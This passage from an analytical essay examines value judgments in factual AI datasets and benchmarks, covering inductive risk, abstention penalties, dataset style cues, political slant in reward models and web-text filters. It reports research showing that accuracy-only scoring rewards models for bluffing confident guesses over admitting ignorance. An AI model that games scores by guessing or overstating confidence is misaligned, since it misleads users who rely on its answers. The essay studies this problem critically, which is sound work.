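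A better test is whether evidence can settle the question. Documents, population records and testimony refute Holocaust denial, so someone can reject it using only epistemic values. In the dispute over Cape Plaka, both sides can agree about which army is there, but they disagree about what makes land part of a country.

Someone who takes international law as the standard can defend the answer "Ukraine" as more than a personal preference, because the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity in March 2014 by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. A company making a travel app might instead want to know whose border guards a visitor will meet. Loaita Cay is harder even for someone who follows international law, because the tribunal that ruled on the South China Sea in 2016 did not decide who owned the islands. Li's audit puts both places in the same class, although the case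 for a single answer is much weaker for Loaita Cay.

The person sorting the cases can also miss a dispute. Li's contested class includes Mount Ashley on South Georgia, which Wikidata places in the United Kingdom. Li objects that South Georgia is a British Overseas Territory and not part of the United Kingdom proper, but does not mention that Argentina also claims the island.

In Wikidata, the editors who take part in a discussion decide which value has consensus. For a dataset, one researcher or a small team may make that decision, as with the historical accounts that Ortu and colleagues labelled factual. Counting every official statement as a legitimate view would avoid the decision, but it would let any government have a fact recorded as disputed by denying it.

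When a territory is disputed, a dataset's maker can often ask who claims it instead of whose it is. Wikidata has a property for this, "territory claimed by", which can have several values. A question about Loaita Cay, in the Spratly Islands, could stay in the test with China, Vietnam and the Philippines as the reference answer. But Taiwan also claims the Spratlys, so the maker would have to decide whether to list it separately from China.

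## How certain a fact must be, and what errors cost

A fact can be uncertain even when no authority disputes it. Someone who finds the founding date of a town on one local website may be 95% sure that it is right, and then has to decide whether that is sure enough to call it the answer. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that such decisions always involve values. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, quotes the argument in order to attack it. It goes as follows:

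1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, the scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to make a mistake.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their job.

Philosophers call the chance of error in such decisions inductive risk. Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Labelling too few slides as cancerous makes dioxin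 look safer than it is and leads to weak regulation, while labelling too many leads to needless regulation. An industry-sponsored review of the slides in the 1990s helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

Those slides were in effect a small labelled dataset, and the dispute was about the labels. Douglas does not think scientists may call a slide healthy because they want dioxin to be safe. In her view, values may affect how much evidence scientists demand, but they are not evidence. She adds that we expect people to consider the consequences of their mistakes, which is why reckless driving is a crime, and she sees no good reason to exempt scientists.

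### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a claim has probability q of being true. Let A be the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − q) × A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of q × R. Accepting is better when

(1 − q) × A < q × R, which is the same as q > A / (A + R).

The threshold for accepting a claim depends only on how bad it would be to wrongly accept it compared with wrongly rejecting it. If wrongly accepting the claim that a certain drug is safe during pregnancy would be 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 99 / (99 + 1), or 99%. For the claim that a certain team won a cup match in 1931, the two mistakes may be about equally bad, which gives a threshold of 50%. If the evidence makes each claim 95% likely, a dataset's maker should accept the sports result but not the medical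 claim.

The threshold can also be very low. Douglas notes that emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, so that doctors miss as few real ones as possible. If missing a heart attack is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, doctors should treat anyone whose chance of having a heart attack is above 5%.

People can reasonably disagree about these ratios. A doctor who has seen pregnant women go without treatment they needed might think that wrongly accepting the drug's safety is only nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Her threshold would be 90%, and she would accept the claim on the same evidence. The label then depends on a value judgment, although both people agree on the evidence and neither is thinking wishfully. The mushroom dataset that classed species of unknown edibility as poisonous relied on an unstated threshold of this kind.

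A dataset's maker can usually also leave the claim out. The dataset loses little when there are plenty of other facts to ask about, so the maker can be strict. OpenAI could drop every SimpleQA question on which its trainers disagreed and still have thousands left.

### Penalties for wrong answers

The same reasoning applies to a model that has to decide whether to answer a question. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −p for a wrong answer. A model with probability q of being right can expect q − (1 − q) × p points from answering, which is more than 0 only if

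q > p / (1 + p).

This is the earlier formula with A = p and R = 1. With no penalty, any guess is worth making. Answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3, and above 90% with a penalty of 9.

Wei and colleagues suggested this kind of scoring for SimpleQA, but said that users would have to set a "somewhat arbitrary" penalty for their own purposes. The choice of penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. The table gives scores, in points per 100 questions, for their published results under three penalties.

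| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 42.7 | −5.4 | −390.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 38.2 | −22.6 | −509.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 28.9 | −7.2 | −296.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 5.1 | −14.5 | −171.3 |

GPT-4o outscores Claude 3.5 Sonnet only if the penalty is below about 0.38. Claude 3 Haiku scores best of the four with a penalty of 9, because it declined three quarters of the questions, even though it gave the fewest correct answers. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would outscore all four models under either penalty. These comparisons are a little unfair, since the models might have declined more often if the prompt had stated the penalty.

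Wei and colleagues reported an F-score instead, the same kind of combined measure that Haas and colleagues used in their audit. With c right answers, i wrong ones and n abstentions, the F-score is 2c / (2c + 2i + n). It has no explicit penalty for wrong answers, but it still sets a threshold for when to guess. It follows from the formula that a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds about half the model's current F-score. This is lower than the 50% threshold that Wei and colleagues give. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, would gain on average from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right. The formula therefore encourages models that know less to guess more, which is an odd rule if the aim is to avoid misleading users.

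The grading rules also determine how much an error counts against a model. If a model names the right footballer and adds that it thinks another player scored too, but isn't sure, SimpleQA counts the response as wrong despite the hedge. Someone who thinks that a warning reduces the harm of an error might penalise the response less.

Unlike plain accuracy, TruthfulQA gives an abstention the same score as a right answer. Lin and colleagues count a response as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" scores 1, as a right answer does, and a wrong answer scores 0. Answering can therefore lower the score but never raise it, and a model that always abstained would get a perfect score for truthfulness. For this reason, Lin and colleagues also measured how informative the responses were.

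### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give a model no reason to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who bluff in an exam. If a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains, because a guess is sometimes right.

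Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user, but a 5 or 6 for a fair response with some factual errors, so even there a bluff might score higher than admitting ignorance. They conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination will not help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

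Models will always be unsure about some things. If a person's birthday appears only once in the training text, for example in an obituary, a model has no pattern to infer it from. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain when asked about these birthdays, but developers who select models by accuracy have an incentive not to teach it that.

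They propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer, as some human exams do, to make clear how confident a model must be to answer. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3, which they use in later work.) They would like the penalty to match the real-life harm of errors, but think this is impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users.

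Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. But with a penalty of 1 point per error, its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the scoring rule was included with the questions, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tried, including zero, though at zero the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

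Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to two OpenAI models. When the questions did not mention scoring, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini had higher accuracy but made almost four times as many errors. When told that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini guessed more and got 21.8% right, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. This suggests that GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower in the first test largely because it abstained more often.

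These results are good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing. They are weaker evidence that the scores are the main reason hallucinations persist, because the experiments did not examine how developers respond to scores when training a model.

Some benchmark makers have started to penalise errors. Jackson and colleagues subtract a point for each wrong answer in AA-Omniscience, and tell models that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. In their original results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first overall with 36% accuracy because it made fewer errors. A model that always abstained would have come fourth out of 36. The benchmark's current version keeps the one-point penalty. Anthropic has reported a similar "net score" for its own models. However, Kalai and colleagues point out that developers often still report plain accuracy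 on SimpleQA, as Google did when it announced Gemini 3.

A penalty of 1 is appropriate only if a false answer does exactly as much harm as a true one does good, although it may look neutral because it equals the reward for a right answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which may do little harm, with a made-up weight limit for a lift. The direction of the error matters too, since a weight limit that is too high is much worse than one that is too low. A benchmark's maker can tell the model the penalty but still has to choose it. The maker could publish scores for several penalties and let readers pick the one that suits them.

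### Reporting probabilities instead

Leaving the choice to the reader is close to what Jeffrey proposed in his reply to Rudner. Jeffrey agrees that a scientist who accepts hypotheses must make value judgments, but denies that accepting hypotheses is a scientist's job. In his view, a scientist should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it.

Jeffrey discusses a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of ball bearings for roller skates. Tests on a sample might make it equally probable that each batch is good, yet we could sensibly use the bearings and throw away the vaccine. Rudner had used this kind of example to support his own argument. Jeffrey points out that the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. A doctor might want more certainty before giving it to a child than a vet would before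 giving it to a pet monkey. The doctor and the vet can use the same probability, but no single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis can suit them both.

This objection is even stronger for datasets. A factory inspector usually knows what the ball bearings are for, but quiz enthusiasts writing years ago could not have known that developers would use their questions to train chatbots. Any threshold for such a dataset has to cover uses that nobody has thought of yet.

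A dataset could follow Jeffrey's advice by storing a probability with each answer, such as 95% for a founding date, but those probabilities are hard to determine. OpenAI's check suggests that SimpleQA's answers are about 97% reliable on average, but some are practically certain and others may be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

Models can also state probabilities. When Wei and colleagues asked models how confident they were, more confident answers were more often correct, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. Rewarding accurate confidence would not be enough by itself, because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model could get every question wrong and still have perfectly accurate confidence if it always reported 0%.

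Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that to report that a hypothesis has a probability of 95%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that its probability is 95%, and that this acceptance needs its own threshold. Douglas repeats this objection and writes that, to her knowledge, Rudner's critics have not addressed it. But Jeffrey did briefly answer it, saying that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He also admitted that his view had serious difficulties, one of which is that physics textbooks list laws without probabilities.

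Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, defend a version of Rudner's objection that doesn't depend on the word "accept". Anyone who estimates a probability has to decide how many possible sources of error to consider and how precise to be. They could always check more, and stopping has advantages and disadvantages.

Reporting probabilities doesn't remove every value judgment, but it often makes the remaining ones matter less. Whether a sports result is 94% or 96% certain will hardly ever change what anyone does. But if a medical claim must be 99% certain to count as fact, the difference between 98.5% and 99.5% determines whether it does, and few dataset makers could estimate a probability that precisely.

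### Counting only the cost to knowledge

The philosopher Isaac Levi separated accepting a claim as true from acting on it. On Levi's view, someone who wants only to find the truth still has to weigh the risk of believing something false against the risk of missing something true, but she can measure both by their effect on her knowledge. She still needs a threshold for how certain a claim must be before she accepts it, but she sets it without considering the harm that a false belief might do to patients or companies.

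For a benchmark, this works rather well. Suppose that 1,000 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions were doubtful and that 100 of these had wrong reference answers. If OpenAI kept them all, a perfect model would lose about 2.3 percentage points. If it dropped all 1,000, scores would be slightly less precise. For a model that scored 50%, the standard error (how much a score varies by chance) would rise from 0.76 to 0.87 points. Dropping them is probably better, and OpenAI can decide that without considering whom a wrong date might harm. The calculation leaves out any loss of scope, which could occur because doubtful questions may differ from the rest, but scope is an epistemic value too.

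Treating all errors as equally serious works less well for training than for testing. A developer who trains a medical chatbot expects people to act on its answers, so the maker of the training dataset can hardly treat a wrong dose as no more serious than a wrong football score.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, also think that science can rely on its own standards. They argue that the possibility of error does not by itself show that scientists need moral values to deal with it, and that using moral values would make the problem worse because people find it harder to agree about values than about evidence. They add that a threshold isn't harmfully arbitrary if scientists fix it in advance, and that scientists rarely accept a theory on the basis of one statistical test.

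Dataset makers can fix a rule in advance, as OpenAI did when it required two trainers to agree. This prevents them from relaxing the standard for answers they like, but they still need a reason to require two trainers rather than five. If the reason is that five would cost too much, it is a practical reason that few people would find troubling.

### Hedging until nobody doubts the claim

Gregor Betz, another defender of the value-free ideal, thinks scientists can avoid inductive risk without giving exact probabilities. They can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence doesn't support an exact figure, they can give a range, and if it doesn't support a range, an order of magnitude. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has rules for expressing uncertainty. In its reports, for example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

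A dataset can often reduce the risk of error by asking for less precision. Haas and colleagues added acceptable ranges to the numerical answers in SimpleQA Verified, and a question can ask for the decade in which a town was founded instead of the year. Hedging a medical claim takes away more of its usefulness. "A trial of 500 pregnant women found no increase in birth defects" may be beyond reasonable doubt, but it doesn't settle whether a pregnant woman should take the drug. Hicks and colleagues regard this as the central problem. A more cautious claim is less likely to be wrong but also less useful, and somebody has to decide how much usefulness to give up.

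Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, replied to Betz that the IPCC does not avoid the problem. "Beyond reasonable doubt" can't mean that error is impossible, because then jurors could never convict anyone. The standard must allow some risk of error, and someone has to decide how much. Courts set it high largely because they think convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, which is a moral judgment.

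John also discussed how the IPCC handled the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the panel projected a range for sea-level rise that excluded possible rapid changes in ice flow, because it thought the published research was too limited. The panel stated this exclusion, and the projection was accurate as worded. But a town planner who took the top of the range as the worst case would have built the sea wall too low. Deciding which evidence is good enough to include carries its own inductive risk, even when the conclusion is carefully worded.

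He tentatively suggested another way to defend the panel. Values might justify the practice of holding every claim to one high standard, without influencing the decision about any particular claim. Similarly, because nobody knows who will use a dataset, its maker could include only claims that almost anyone would consider certain enough. Jeffrey had already objected that the strictest standard is wrong for everyone whose own standard is less strict, such as the vet in his example. The objection is weaker for a dataset than for a vaccine, since a user who accepts less certainty can add more facts from elsewhere. But a medical dataset built this way would still leave out much of what doctors act on every day.

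### Facts almost nobody doubts

Douglas accepts that values play little or no part when scientists would "have to stretch their imaginations to create any uncertainty at all". Under the threshold formula, if a claim is 99.9999% likely to be true, accepting it is the better choice unless a false acceptance would be about a million times as bad as a false rejection. Nobody could reasonably think that about the claim that Paris is the capital of France, so people with very different values will label it the same way.

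For a claim that is 97% likely to be true, the average for SimpleQA, the decision changes if wrongly accepting the claim would do more than about 32 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. Such a ratio would be absurd for the date of a pop album's certification but fairly ordinary for the safety of a drug. Inductive risk therefore affects only the labels of entries that are both somewhat uncertain and likely to matter to someone. Medical claims, causes of historical events and death tolls are more likely to meet both conditions than facts about television episodes.

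Scoring is different because the uncertainty is the model's. The dataset's maker may be certain that Michio Sugeno won the Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, while a model gives his name only a 60% chance. The model should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and abstain if it is 9. Whoever builds a benchmark entirely from undisputed facts still has to choose that penalty, even if they choose zero.

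## What models learn from factual training data

Training a model on undisputed facts may change more than its answers to factual questions. Training strengthens whatever helps the model tell true entries from false ones, and this can also affect how it treats statements unlike those in the dataset. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether it affects how models treat political statements. Earlier studies had found a left-leaning slant in chatbots, but developers usually train chatbots to be helpful, harmless and truthful all at once, so those studies could not show which aim, if any, had caused it. Fulay and colleagues trained for truthfulness alone.

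### Reward models trained on facts

They used reward models, which score texts. Developers use such scores to train other models, so a slant in the scores can reach a chatbot. The training data came from four factual datasets:

- TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions
- FEVER, whose claims annotators checked against Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions
- about 4,000 simple statements generated by GPT-4 and Gemini, such as that orangutans are great apes

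Each training example paired a true statement with a false one. The usual way to train a reward model on pairs is to minimise

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ is the reward for the true statement, r₂ is the reward for the false one, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss is 0.69 if both statements get the same reward and 0.13 if the true one gets 2 points more. Nothing in the formula determines the reward for a statement that is neither true nor false, such as a demand for lower taxes, but the model will still give it one.

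Fulay and colleagues removed the political items they found in the datasets, then trained Pythia models of three sizes. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. To test the models, they had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning statement calls for less, to promote innovation and growth.

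Left-leaning statements got a higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four datasets, and the slant was usually larger in larger models. This is weaker evidence than the same result in 12 independent trials, because all the models came from one family and scored the same political statements.

The slant varied by topic. Each number in the table combines the overall slant with the adjustment for that topic, so a positive number means that right-leaning statements scored higher.

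| Topic | Right-leaning minus left-leaning reward |
|---|---|
| Death penalty | +0.151 |
| Taxation | +0.031 |
| Gun control | −0.045 |
| Climate change | −0.066 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 |
| Labor unions | −0.232 |

Later studies have found left-leaning slants in chatbots too. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found a left-leaning slant that was greater in larger models. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), even the most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, answered a US voter survey only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. But these models had been through every stage of training, so the results do not show that factual data caused the slant.

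### Leftover politics and style

Political content in the factual datasets probably doesn't explain the slant. Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets for political keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA was political, and less than 1% of each of the other three. A separate search with GPT-3.5 also found very little. The searches may have missed a few items, but probably too few to produce a slant across four such different datasets.

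Another possibility is that false statements and right-leaning statements share a style. If both often contained "not", for example, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements with that word. To check, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only single words and phrases of two or three words. On the generated facts, it leaned the same way as the reward models, so style may explain the slant there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relationship to those of the reward models.

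The direction of the slant also makes negation alone an unlikely explanation. True answers in TruthfulQA often deny a misconception, so they contain more negations than false ones. In FEVER, annotators made many false claims by negating true ones. A model that had learned only about negation should therefore lean in opposite directions after training on the two datasets. But the slant was left-leaning in all but one of 12 cases, so each dataset must have produced it in at least two of the three model sizes. Subtler cues, such as the tone of a whole sentence, are harder to rule out, because the simple classifier could not detect them.

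### Choosing true answers without the question

Audits of TruthfulQA show how much the style of the answer options can reveal about which one is correct. The original multiple-choice version had one correct option per question. For a question about what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, two of the options, smoking weed and smoking marijuana, mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer. On other questions, the correct option is the one least like the rest. Alex Turner built a program that used these two patterns to choose answers without seeing the questions. It was right about two thirds of the time, compared with 22% for random guessing.

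Lin and colleagues then released a version with one true and one false answer per question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six features of the answers' wording, including length, hedging and number of negations. The classifier had no access to the questions, but it correctly classified 68.9% of the answers as true or false, where chance is 50%. Without the count of negations, its accuracy was 62.5%. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues also report that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose between the answers without the questions, and that it reached 83% accuracy.

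Other datasets have similar problems. In HaluEval's question-answering set, which tests whether models can recognise hallucinations, false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. Fulay and colleagues made false SciQ statements by substituting a wrong option for the right one, producing phrases such as "protective energy from a warm cola". A model could reject this without knowing any physics, because nobody talks about "protective energy".

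Some of these cues arise naturally, since the right answer to a question about a misconception is often "no". But a model that has learned to favor "no" will score well even if it can't identify which beliefs are false. Testing it on unseen questions from the same dataset won't reveal the problem, because those questions contain the same cues.

Namjoo and colleagues therefore had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the negations, hedging and extra length. The classifier that used only the six features got every pair wrong. The researchers also trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, using TruthfulQA's answers as examples. Five of the nine did worse than chance on the new pairs, and the one based on Llama 3.2 3B was right 26.7% of the time. Training that classifier on 476 pairs chosen to balance the cues raised its accuracy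 to 45.0%, still below chance.

The nine classifiers trained on all of TruthfulQA scored between 53% and 68% on 131 ordinary factual questions, whose answers had no deliberate cues. They had learned only a little that helped them recognise true answers. Namjoo and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on top of each model, and retraining a whole model might work better. Even so, a developer who trains a model on TruthfulQA cannot infer from a better TruthfulQA score that the model has become more truthful.

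Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may have learned artefacts of the datasets, such as the habits of people who write true and false statements for them. If so, the models' political slant is not clear evidence of how truthfulness affects a model's politics.

### What the base model had already learned

A reward model usually starts as a base model, which has already learned from a huge collection of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that learning survives reward-model training by training reward models from two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same data with the same settings. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the reward models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom if they were based on Llama, and words about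 love and relationships if they were based on Gemma.

The gap narrowed during training but did not close after about 77,000 comparisons between responses. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and Fulay and colleagues' generated statements make about 2,000 pairs, so these datasets were probably too small to erase what Pythia had already learned. The two studies are only indirectly comparable, since a preference for freedom over love is not a party position.

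Pythia's base models were trained on The Pile. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues used language models to classify a sample of its documents. Most were neutral, but 4.46% leaned left and 1.75% leaned right. Across several models and their training data, the models' positions on eight policy issues correlated strongly with those in the documents, at 0.88 on average. For Pythia the correlation was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. The study did not test whether changing the documents would change the models' positions, so these correlations don't show that the documents caused them.

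The study closest to a repeat of Fulay and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the liberal lean comes from the base model. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained classifiers to recognise true statements from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. The training statements came from Wikipedia articles on uncontroversial subjects, such as the genre of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When applied to 360 statements on disputed subjects such as climate change and election integrity, the classifiers rated most of the liberal ones as true.

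Kozlowski and colleagues then told Llama to respond as a conservative Republican. Without retraining, the classifiers now labeled most of the same liberal statements false. Accuracy on uncontroversial statements stayed high, though one of the three classifiers fell from 97% to 88%. A classifier trained on plain facts can therefore work well on other plain facts while its labels for political statements depend on a one-sentence instruction. This fits the idea that reward models get their political leanings from associations in the base model, although Kozlowski and colleagues did not train any reward models.

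Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, might also shift political scores whatever the data contains. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, trained four models on political and non-political datasets and gave them a questionnaire about politics. Non-political text changed the scores about as often as political text did. This challenges the findings of Fulay and colleagues, who did not train a comparison group on data unrelated to truth. But the questionnaire is unreliable, since rephrasing the instructions also changes the scores. The two kinds of text may also have moved the scores in different directions.

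Later training can still affect how a model judges claims. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, compared two models that started from the same version of Llama, one trained further by Meta and the other with an open recipe called Tülu 3. They asked each model to check claims from social media posts and varied the poster's job. Only the Tülu model came to doubt posters in lower-status jobs, such as line cooks, more than it had before the further training. The change was less than one percentage point, and none of seven commercial models doubted lower-status posters more. The Tülu recipe combines many choices, so AlDahoul and Zaki could not trace the effect to a particular set of examples.

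### Whether the evidence favours one side

A reward model could also prefer left-leaning statements because more of them are true. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that training for honesty must move models to the left, because the political right more often rejects the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. He cites Fulay and colleagues in support.

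This is plausible for some factual claims. A model that accepts human-caused climate change will disagree with people who deny it, which shouldn't count as a defect. But many of the statements Fulay and colleagues used are about what governments should do, and evidence alone can't make those true. The explanation also doesn't fit the pattern across topics well, because the slant was more than three times as large on labor unions as on climate change, where the scientific evidence is much clearer.

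*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used a better test, because some of the correct answers favour government intervention and others favour free markets. The test drew on published findings about economic causes and effects where supporters of each would expect different results, such as the effect of a minimum wage rise on hiring. In 878 cases, the finding matched what one side expected. On average, 20 models were right about 70.3% of the findings that favoured intervention and 59.8% of those that favoured markets.

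This gap could arise without bias, because 57.7% of the findings favoured intervention. A model that guessed at random, choosing the intervention side 57.7% of the time, would correctly predict 57.7% of the findings on that side and 42.3% of the others. Its guesses would favour intervention no more often than the findings did, and it would make about 214 mistakes in each direction.

The real models' mistakes leaned slightly towards intervention. The share favouring intervention exceeded the share favouring markets by 2.3 percentage points for closed models and 7.3 for open ones. So the models' answers partly followed the evidence, but also favoured intervention more than the evidence did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were exceptions, as they were slightly more accurate on findings that favoured markets.

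### An experiment to separate the explanations

Fulay and colleagues' political statements cannot distinguish a political slant from a preference for true claims. Suppose a reward model gives true claims t points more than false ones, and left-leaning claims s points more than right-leaning ones. The average gap between left and right is then

gap = s + (p_L − p_R) × t,

where p_L and p_R are the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning claims that are true. If t is 1, and 60% of the left-leaning claims but only 50% of the right-leaning ones are true, the gap is 0.1 even if s is zero.

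A better test would use factual claims that evidence can settle, with the same share of true claims on each side. The second term then disappears, and any remaining gap is a slant. Researchers could train several versions of a reward model to see which change reduces the slant.

| Explanation | Change that should reduce the slant |
|---|---|
| Leftover politics | Train only on subjects far from politics, such as chemistry |
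| Style cues | Match the style of true and false statements |
| Earlier training | Start from a base model with different political leanings |
| Better evidence for one side | Test on equal shares of true claims from each side |

The experiment also needs a version trained on the same statements with the true and false labels shuffled. If this version leans left just as much, learning to recognise truth did not cause the slant. Researchers should also measure the base model's preferences before training, for example by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two statements in each pair.

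Researchers can also test the influence of earlier training by changing a model's internal activity. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a pattern of activity in Llama 3.1 8B that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text. Removing or strengthening the pattern changed what the model wrote. If removing the pattern from a reward model removed the slant without affecting the model's accuracy on plain facts, that would be good evidence that the slant came from partisan associations.

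### Filters for web text

Base models learn mostly from web pages, and developers use filters to decide which pages to keep. For GPT-3, OpenAI used an early and influential filter, a classifier that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and applied it to articles from US high school newspapers. The filter tended to give higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas.

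When Gururangan and colleagues compared news sources with good and bad records for factual accuracy, the filter did not reliably score the accurate ones higher. It measured how closely a text resembled certain kinds of writing, and a false story can resemble a newspaper article as closely as a true one. This weakens the defense that the filter is useful because careful writing is more likely to be true.

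Newer filters often look for educational text. For the dataset FineWeb-Edu, released in 2024, researchers at the company Hugging Face had Llama 3 rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller classifier to imitate the ratings. They kept pages that scored at least 3, less than a tenth of the text. Models trained on these pages did better on tests of school and university knowledge. But a page that is useful for teaching is not necessarily more accurate than the pages the filter rejects. The rating instructions also favoured material for schoolchildren over highly technical writing, which suits some users better than others.

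Audits of filters have also found preferences that their makers may not have intended. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves to study ten filters. Some of the quality filters in effect selected pages by topic, and some filters meant to keep English text missed English from certain parts of the world. A model may therefore never be trained on a fact that appears mainly on the excluded pages, even if those pages are accurate.

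Filtering seems to have less effect on the political balance. Ceron and colleagues compared two collections used to train the model Olmo 3. The broader collection had 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the more heavily filtered collection had 1.66. The collection used to teach Olmo 3 to follow instructions was the most lopsided they examined, with a ratio of 6.28, although less than 3% of its documents leaned either way.

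## Candidates for a value-free factual dataset

People with limited time and practical aims made the datasets and filters discussed so far, so their value judgments might be there only because nobody tried hard to avoid them. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer, immune to worldly pressures, could build an algorithm without relying on values. We can ask the same about datasets by taking the most promising designs and identifying what somebody would still have to decide.

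Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, offer a useful test, which is to look for "bifurcation points", where people with the same evidence but different moral or political values would reach incompatible conclusions. The values must be ones that somebody actually holds, and conclusions that merely differ don't count. For example, if one researcher measures absolute poverty and another measures relative poverty, their conclusions can differ and both be right.

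| Design | Sample question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random arithmetic | What is 4,871 × 236? | 1,149,556 |
| Complete register | What is the atomic number of dubnium? | 105 |
| Sample of users' questions | how much paracetamol can i take in a day | 4 grams |
| Items that opposed reviewers accept | In what year did the US Supreme Court decide *Roe v. Wade*? | 1973 |
| Forecasts | Will the US unemployment rate for June 2027 be above 4.5%? | Unknown until July 2027 |

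### Arithmetic and proofs

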